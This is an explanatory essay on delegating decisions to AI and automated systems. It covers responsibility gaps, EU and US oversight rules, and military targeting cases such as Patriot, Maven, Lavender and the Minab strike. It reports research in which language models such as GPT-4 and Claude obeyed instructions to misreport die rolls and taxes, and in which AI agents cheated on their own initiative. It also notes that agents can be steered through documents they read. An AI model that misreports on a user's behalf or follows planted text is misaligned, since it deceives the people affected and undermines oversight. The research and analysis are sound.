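Dykstra argues that firms' long experience of managing chains of human subcontractors may not carry over to AI systems. People work slowly enough for meetings and audits to keep up, and they often say when they are unsure. AI systems sound much the same whether or not their claims are well founded. Anyone who can influence the documents an agent reads may also be able to steer it.

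Tomašev and colleagues propose that when an agent behaves suspiciously, the system should automatically cancel the permissions that agent has passed down the chain. This requires an up-to-date record of which agent holds which permission and a plan for half-finished work, because cancelling every permission partway through could leave the firm with 200 hotel rooms booked and no flights.

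## Who answers for a delegated decision?

If the bank's software freezes the wrong account and a customer can't pay her rent, withdrawing the software's authority doesn't settle who is to blame. Nobody at the bank chose her account, and no engineer wrote a rule that picked it out. The bank is the obvious party to hold responsible because it delegated the decision, but some philosophers argue that this can be unfair when the software learned from data how to decide.

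### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who had control. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

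Machines that keep learning while in use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning method but couldn't know what the lift would learn in that building. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it will inevitably make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be fairly blamed, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he wants law and moral practice to deal with the gap.

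The argument depends on what counts as foreseeing an error. The manufacturer couldn't foresee that particular wait, but it could foresee that some passengers would wait too long, and roughly how often. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they guarantee nothing about a single case, which seems hasty. If a haulage firm sends out 100 lorries with worn brakes and one crashes, we blame the firm even though it didn't know which one would. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack.

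*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers couldn't predict what it would learn, and they may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong people. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone can answer for his death, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape his commander's control but not mature enough to bear the blame.

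Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer who launches it is responsible, as he would be for an artillery shell that lands off target. His argument therefore applies only to a machine that in some real sense chooses its own ends. A fraud classifier clearly doesn't. The AI agents in the Hugging Face attack are harder to classify, but OpenAI had a good deal of control over them because it had trained them and set up the test.

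### Answering for the decision to deploy

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use Sparrow's comparison to argue against him. When a militia arms children, they argue, the adults who armed and led them are undoubtedly responsible for the killings. Someone who lets a learner driver drive off alone is negligent for the same reason. Handing a dangerous task to a nearly competent agent does not reduce the responsibility of the person who hands it over. Wood (2024) similarly argues that one or more people will almost always be plainly responsible for deploying autonomous weapons and for what follows.

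Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a gap in blame, though. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard, such as withstanding a certain load or strength of earthquake. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because building for such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere. For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its standard. Regulators might accept, for example, that a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. The company is still responsible for harm that it knew its drug could cause.

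The bank could use the same approach. Suppose a regulator allows one wrong freeze in 1,000, and the software freezes 10,000 accounts in a month. If eight freezes are wrong, the bank should compensate all eight customers but need not discipline anyone. If 40 are wrong, someone probably chose, tested or monitored the software badly. A regulator should set the limit because the customers bear a risk they never agreed to, and a bank that set its own limit would mostly count its own costs. Simpson and Müller consider the fair distribution of such risks more important than finding a culprit for every death.

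An institution can also decide beforehand who will answer. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that someone of high military or political standing publicly accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. They call this "blank check" responsibility. They don't endorse using the weapons, and they admit that the arrangement resembles scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair.

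This works well for compensation. Employers already pay for damage that their drivers cause at work, even if they chose and trained those drivers carefully. It works less well for punishment, because imprisoning a general for an act he could not have prevented seems unjust, even if he signed a form accepting responsibility. But the law can often punish poor control instead of the harmful act. The case against Knight Capital rested on its inadequate safeguards, so nobody had to show that an employee intended the erroneous orders.

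### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on a junior employee who never agreed to take it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

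One of her cases is Air France flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but a verdict of pilot error leaves out the people who designed the automation and the training.

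The same thing could happen to a bank analyst who has only 14 seconds to approve each freeze. The records would show that she approved the freeze that led to a customer losing her home. If nobody could have spotted the mistake in that time, most of the blame belongs to the manager who set the workload. An investigation should therefore establish how long she had, what she could see and whether she was really free to refuse, so that a firm can't use a person in the loop mainly as someone to blame.

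### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also appeal to people who want a dishonest result but would rather not ask for it openly. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments.

Most of the studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants privately saw the result of a die roll and reported it, ten times. They earned one US cent for each point they reported, so an honest person could expect about 35 cents and someone who always reported a six got 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine. Those who delegated wrote a rule for each possible roll, chose a set of example reports to train the machine, or turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

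| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine rules | About 75% |
| Chose its training data | About 50% |
| Set its goal | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how directly people have to face their own dishonesty. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to face the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall when people wrote explicit rules.

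The goal dial may exaggerate the effect, because only one of its seven settings meant full accuracy, and a person who chose the middle without much thought may have looked like a partial cheat. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated using the dial did so to the fullest extent, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

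In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked the model for no more cheating than they asked the human. This suggests that letting people give vague instructions encourages dishonest requests more than using a machine as the agent does. A firm that tells an AI agent to get better terms from its suppliers is much closer to turning the dial than to writing the rules.

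The agents' behaviour differed far more than the requests did. When instructed to cheat fully, human agents obeyed 42% of the time, even though they earned a bonus for doing what the principal wanted. GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time. Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants declared their earnings and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Human agents obeyed fully dishonest instructions 26% of the time, and GPT-4 61%. In this game, people did ask machines for slightly more cheating. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

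GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly obeyed. In the die game, Llama complied with 79% of fully dishonest requests and the other models with 98%. The researchers tried three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting it. They placed each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. Most of these reduced cheating, and the flat ban at the end of the request reduced it most. But a developer would have to write a separate ban for every task and add it automatically, because a user who wants to cheat won't add one. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded best to the warnings.

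Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on current models. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured how often AI agents in teams cheated on their own initiative, which is a different behaviour, but its results suggest that models now vary widely. When a teammate stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time after an honest teammate posted a message and 98% of the time after a dishonest one did. Compliance rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how any particular model would behave today.

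The die game involved tiny sums and no identifiable victim, so its rates won't apply to a company's accounts. The finding about vague goals is still a good reason not to accept "I only told it to maximise profit" as an excuse. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for principals to claim ignorance, and always leaving people the option of doing the task themselves. In both the die and the tax studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

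### Is a human judgment owed?

Some people object to delegating certain decisions even if the machine is accurate, the principal is honest and somebody has agreed to answer for the result. They think a person facing prison or the loss of a child is owed a decision by someone who can understand what that means. This may be why jury service was among the tasks that people in Lubars and Tan's survey least wanted to give to AI.

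In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow applies this idea to war. He argues that killing by machine fails to respect the enemy's humanity, but concedes that the strongest version of the argument works only if we think of the robot as the killer. The objection is weaker if the robot is only a weapon an officer uses to kill. Other philosophers argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules, and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects these arguments, along with Sparrow's responsibility gap, and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

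The main reply is that people are also owed an accurate decision. Simpson and Müller attribute a version of it to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who would permit robots in war if fewer people would die than with human soldiers. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 600 disability claims a year and software would wrongly refuse 400. Insisting on human judgment would then leave 200 more people a year without money they are entitled to, and it would be hard to explain to them how this respects them.

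The reply is less convincing when the software misjudges different people from those officials would have misjudged. If officials would have judged 150 of its 400 victims correctly, the software has made those claimants worse off, and they may all have the same unusual illness. The reply also depends on there being a right answer. Whether someone's earnings are below a limit is a fact, but no record can show that a sentence of four years was correct and five was a mistake. For decisions like sentencing, calling the software more accurate may only mean that it agrees more often with past judges.

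For decisions about benefits, a reasonable compromise is to let the software decide first and give anyone it refuses a prompt hearing before a person with the power to reverse the decision. This reduces accuracy less than letting officials overrule the software at will, because the claimant can bring facts the software didn't have. A hearing doesn't help someone who is too ill to appeal, and it is no use when the decision can't be reversed.

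### What civil law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must in most cases confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act counts software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts software that detects financial fraud, so the oversight requirement covers a system used to refuse loans but not one used to block suspicious payments.

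These duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, which gives those people some protection against being blamed for failures they had little control over. But it sets no minimum time per case, and it is doubtful that people can supervise at the speed of these systems.

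The US Department of Homeland Security has a narrower rule. In January 2025 it banned staff from relying on AI outputs as the sole basis for arrests, searches, seizures and citations (CDO Magazine, 2025), civil penalties, or the denial of government benefits. A 2026 revision keeps the ban but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, including its prohibitions, according to MeriTalk. The officer can't waive laws or government-wide policy, and must consult the relevant officials and document the reasons for a waiver, so the written waiver at least identifies who accepted the risk.

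The revision also narrows the duty of human oversight. The 2025 version required it for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new version requires it only for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. FedScoop reports that DHS first presumed some of its uses were high-impact, then decided they weren't, in most cases because the AI only played a supporting role.

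That distinction makes sense for translation, which the revised directive expressly allows, but much less for software that ranks people for investigation. As with the bank's ranked payments, the output is never the sole basis for acting against anyone, but it still determines whom officers will not look at.

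## What have armed forces handed to machines in targeting and air defence?

Armed forces first let machines decide to fire in air defence, where an incoming missile may leave no time for anyone to approve a shot. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, and the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, can select and engage targets under set conditions without a person ordering each shot. Both are rule-based, and the advocacy group ARI notes that engineers can trace afterwards why such a system fired. Patriot batteries still shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

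### Patriot's two modes

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, describes two modes of the Patriot missile system in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation), the computer tracks and classifies whatever the radar detects, but the battery can't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (level 6), the battery fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew has few other ways to influence the decision.

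The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in much lower and busier airspace, where friendly aircraft are far easier to mistake for threats. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

The 1991 Gulf War changed that, because shooting down a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, and the Army was very pleased with the result. According to Hawley, the Army then relied on that mode while cutting its crews' training and experience. He had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

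### The shootings of 2003

In the first incident, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and it did. Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any shot.

In the second incident, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer coordinating several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile it fired homed in on a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died in the two incidents.

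Because of the standby order, using the launcher switch now approved a launch, but the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought that unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The case is a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the Iraq war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every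 enemy missile engaged.

The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous. If there were 2 million observations and a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly firing each time, we would expect two shootings. Testers could hardly have ruled out such a low error rate beforehand. The record looks much worse as a share of engagements, since the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18% of Patriot's total, or two in 11.

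Operators who doubted the software often had little to check it against. The Board found that the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that poor links to other radars could leave a battery "very much alone". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that also blamed training. After 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky. Bainbridge had described this kind of skill loss in industrial plants 20 years earlier.

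The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. By 2017 the Army had added similar incidents to its training and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and the same sort of mistakes still occurred in tests.

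After the F-18 incident, the Air Force immediately barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so the order largely removed the batteries from the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

### From detection to strike

Attacking targets on the ground involves more steps than air defence, and software now helps with nearly all of them. The main US example is the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense started in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system's machine-learning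 components include computer-vision models, which find objects in images, and Anthropic's language model Claude.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that soldiers practised with Maven in exercises. The table combines that account with the CSIS account. The entry on ranking also relies on unnamed sources who spoke to the Washington Post, as reported in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026).

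| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in satellite and drone images | Check the labels |
| Identify and locate | Combines data from many sensors and supplies coordinates | Judge what the object is |
| Check that the target is lawful | Displays relevant intelligence and the positions of friendly forces | Decide whether to keep it on the list |
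| Prioritise | Reportedly ranks targets by importance | Accept or change the order |
| Choose a weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Strike | Passes the request up the chain of command and the order down | Approve and give the order |
| Assess the damage | Helps to analyse the results | Judge whether the strike worked |

NDTV reports that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. However, a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. The official's description is formally correct because a person approves each strike, but Maven's ranking helps determine which buildings officers have time to consider, as with the bank's flagged payments.

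Maven's models also suffer from distribution shift. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. They could do that because exercises and software updates ran on the same 90-day cycle. In a war, soldiers might not discover such a problem until a strike hit the wrong place.

### Speed, staff and targets

The most quoted staffing figure comes from those exercises. Using Maven, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which many consider the most efficient in US history, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The result is impressive, but it compares the cells' output, and the corps was not under enemy fire.

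Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed, but Probasco doesn't claim that any unit has done so. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decision needed only one of them, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

CSIS says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The rate works out at one target every 86 seconds, but it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each one, because planners had prepared many of them before the war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that Maven had helped the military hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. The average is about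 340 a day, which fits an outside estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks. Another official told the conference that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000.

All these numbers measure activity. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without making judgments worse, but its account relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents and gives no error rate. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Outsiders don't know how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, so they can't tell whether Maven improved targeting or only sped it up.

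The military may also find Maven hard to give up. Shortly before the war began, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. One of the Post's sources said the military had become so dependent on the system that the government might use its legal powers to keep access until a replacement was ready.

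### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has published some figures on quality from its 2025 experiments called DASH. Its own Advanced Battle Management System team ran the experiments with several software companies, and its public affairs staff wrote the reports. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, had to produce courses of action, short plans for dealing with a problem.

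In the second experiment, six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Crews then worked with and without the tools. People using ordinary methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools were about 400 times as fast per plan.

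Not all the plans would have worked, though. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team, said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Henley's official report, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the tools were about as accurate as people. The two accounts are compatible if many of the people's plans wouldn't have worked either.

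Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need about 50 minutes for a single problem, and ten seconds is not long enough to notice an unsuitable sensor. In one case Henley mentions, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, a rate that would leave about 90 of the 300 invalid. Past a certain point, an officer given more options would just need another program to choose among them.

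In the third experiment, American, British and Canadian personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were workable. The best tool took under a minute, and 97% of its courses of action were workable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

This compares the best of several tools with people in general, and doesn't show how well people did with a tool's help. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand. People often forgot or misremembered it, while the company behind the best tool had reworked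 all of it into a form its software could use. The third experiment included weather, which had caused trouble in the second, only as effects that people added by hand.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The result is still useful evidence that software can do better than tired people at combining a lot of unfamiliar data under time pressure. It is weak evidence about performance in a real headquarters, where staff know their jobs and the data arrive incomplete, late or deliberately falsified.

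### Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

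The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the army has not released the records and the officers remain anonymous.

If the officers were right, the 20-second check was close to useless. Most of the people wrongly marked would also have been men, so checking that a target was a man would have cleared almost none of them. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

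The officers evidently meant that 10% of the people on the list didn't belong there, but later accounts have been less clear. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls the figure a 10% false positive rate, which in statistics means that the system wrongly marks 10% of all people who aren't militants. Among a million civilians, that would be 100,000 people, far more than the whole reported list. The officers' figure also depends on whom the army counts as a militant, and a looser definition would lower the error rate without making anyone safer.

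### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. There is therefore no published official account of what part AI played, if any.

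Most public information about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They said a US database still listed the site as a military compound. Satellite images had shown walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

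The officials also said some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

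If the officials are correct, staff had relied on software for a check that nobody had assigned to it. Maven could have worked as designed and still displayed a school as a military building. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to rule it out. It has found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. Some targeting experts also want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps. Even people who think the military has delegated too much of its targeting have reason to support delegating more of these checks.

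### Drones that lose contact

Jamming is another reason to delegate. A remotely piloted drone is useless once the enemy cuts its radio link, unless it can carry on by itself. An operator can pick a target on the video feed and let software steer the last stretch, or the drone can search an area and choose its own target, as Harpy-type loitering munitions, which attack radars, have done for decades.

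Letting a drone finish an attack on a target its operator has chosen hands over much less than letting it search for its own. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so what the operator saw is probably still true when it hits. If the drone searches alone for an hour, a bus may have parked beside the target since anyone last looked. ARI argues that losing contact creates the strongest need for autonomy and also removes the person who could call off a mistake. That seems right for a drone that chooses its own targets. When the drone only finishes an attack, the main danger is that its software locks on to the wrong object, which designers can limit by making it break off when it loses sight of the target.

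Ukraine is an obvious source of evidence because both sides use drones and jamming on a very large scale, but so far claims are easier to find than measurements. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is one manufacturer's opinion about weapons that still involve a person, and it doesn't show how often drones that choose their own targets pick the wrong ones.

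### Who set the deadline?

People make terrible mistakes under pressure even without AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. A machine doesn't panic or forget its briefing, and sometimes human intervention makes things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls of an F/A-18 during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch more safely.

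Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a crew facing a large missile attack needs a high level of automation. Operators who distrust the machine and insist on approving each shot could let missiles through. The case for delegation is strongest here because the enemy determines how much time the crew has to respond, and because few other things look like a falling ballistic missile.

The US government's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. There are good military reasons to hit many targets at once, such as surprise. But planners can check a fixed building months before a war, and the school in Minab had stood there for years.

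Faster targeting also increases the number of mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If 1% of a target list is out of date, striking 100 targets a day means one such mistake daily, and striking 1,000 means ten. The rate will probably rise as well if the same staff have less time for each target. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing tasks, he said, can speed up these errors. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

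Extra strikes may also achieve little. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. As a target list grows, each new target is usually less valuable, but hitting the wrong building does just as much harm.

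Before a war, analysts could use some of the time that software saves to investigate a random 300 entries on the target list from scratch. If 1% of the list was out of date, they would very probably find at least one bad entry and have reason to check the rest. The Pentagon instead cut the teams that map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to strike. No member of those teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack, according to the officials who described the inquiry.

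## What can be delegated in intelligence work and in crises between states?

If the officials who described the Minab inquiry are right, the strike began with an intelligence mistake, an outdated database entry. Intelligence is itself a form of delegation. A president can't inspect another country's missile sites or listen to its cabinet, so decision-makers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service, as a US counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin explains in *AI and expertise*. The services now pass some of that work to machines, mainly because they collect more than their staff can look at.

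The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and makes maps, says it receives more data than human analysts can process. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, its then director, Whitworth (2025), said that it stored more than 290 petabytes in the cloud and received millions of detections (objects picked out by software) a day. In testimony to Congress, NGA (2026) put its workforce at over 15,000. If there were three million detections a day, each employee would have about 200 to check, or one every 2.4 minutes of an eight-hour day spent on nothing else. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, Bredenkamp expects the volume of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

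### What the agencies have automated

Software can help with satellite collection without choosing where to look. In tests during military exercises, new software cut the time needed to create a request to photograph a place from 60 minutes to five, according to Whitworth. *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites in two years and uses AI to detect anomalies in its operations.

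Agencies hand over more when they use AI to sort material. Computer vision examines images before analysts do and helps them know which to open, Rear Admiral Michael Baker explains in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages. This lets its analysts concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do work that now takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

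Some finished intelligence products are now made without any human involvement. NGA labels these reports "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that they circulate at the highest levels of the US government. The label shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the report or both. That is more useful than a general warning, but to judge how far to trust a report, readers also need to know how often similar reports have been wrong. And if an analyst repeats a report's claim elsewhere without the label, readers there lose the information it gave.

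The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and produced its first AI-generated intelligence report that year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the agency plans to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said these won't do the thinking for analysts but will help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. That distinction is hard to maintain, because choosing those conclusions is much of an analyst's thinking.

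Officials are more cautious about warning, the job of telling leaders that an attack may be coming. Whitworth said a person may need to double-check a model's work on warning, targeting and the safety of navigation. Allied services publish much less. The heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 wrote in the *Financial Times* in September 2024 that both services used generative AI for tasks such as summarising and finding key information.

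Most of the agencies' figures measure speed. Whitworth said NGA had made 7,500 maps covering Latin America in about eight weeks instead of seven and a half years. One of his few accuracy figures comes from the office that handles safety messages for ships, which sorts 1,100 automated messages a day with 35% fewer data-entry errors. Staff there can check an entry against the original message, but analysts can't check a judgement about a foreign leader's plans this way.

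### A million images, 100 launchers

Suppose a detector searches a million satellite images for missile launchers, and 100 of the images contain one. It flags 99% of those 100 images and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. That produces 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alert in 100 is real, even though the detector's maker could truthfully call it 99% accurate.

The detector is still worth having because, at a minute per image, 21 analysts could check all the alerts in a day, whereas checking every image would take about 2,100 analysts. As with a program that monitors AI agents, the best way to improve the alerts is to reduce the number of false ones.

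| Empty images wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Running a second detector on the alerts can help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would leave 98 true alerts and about 100 false ones. The two detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, if both were trained on similar pictures.

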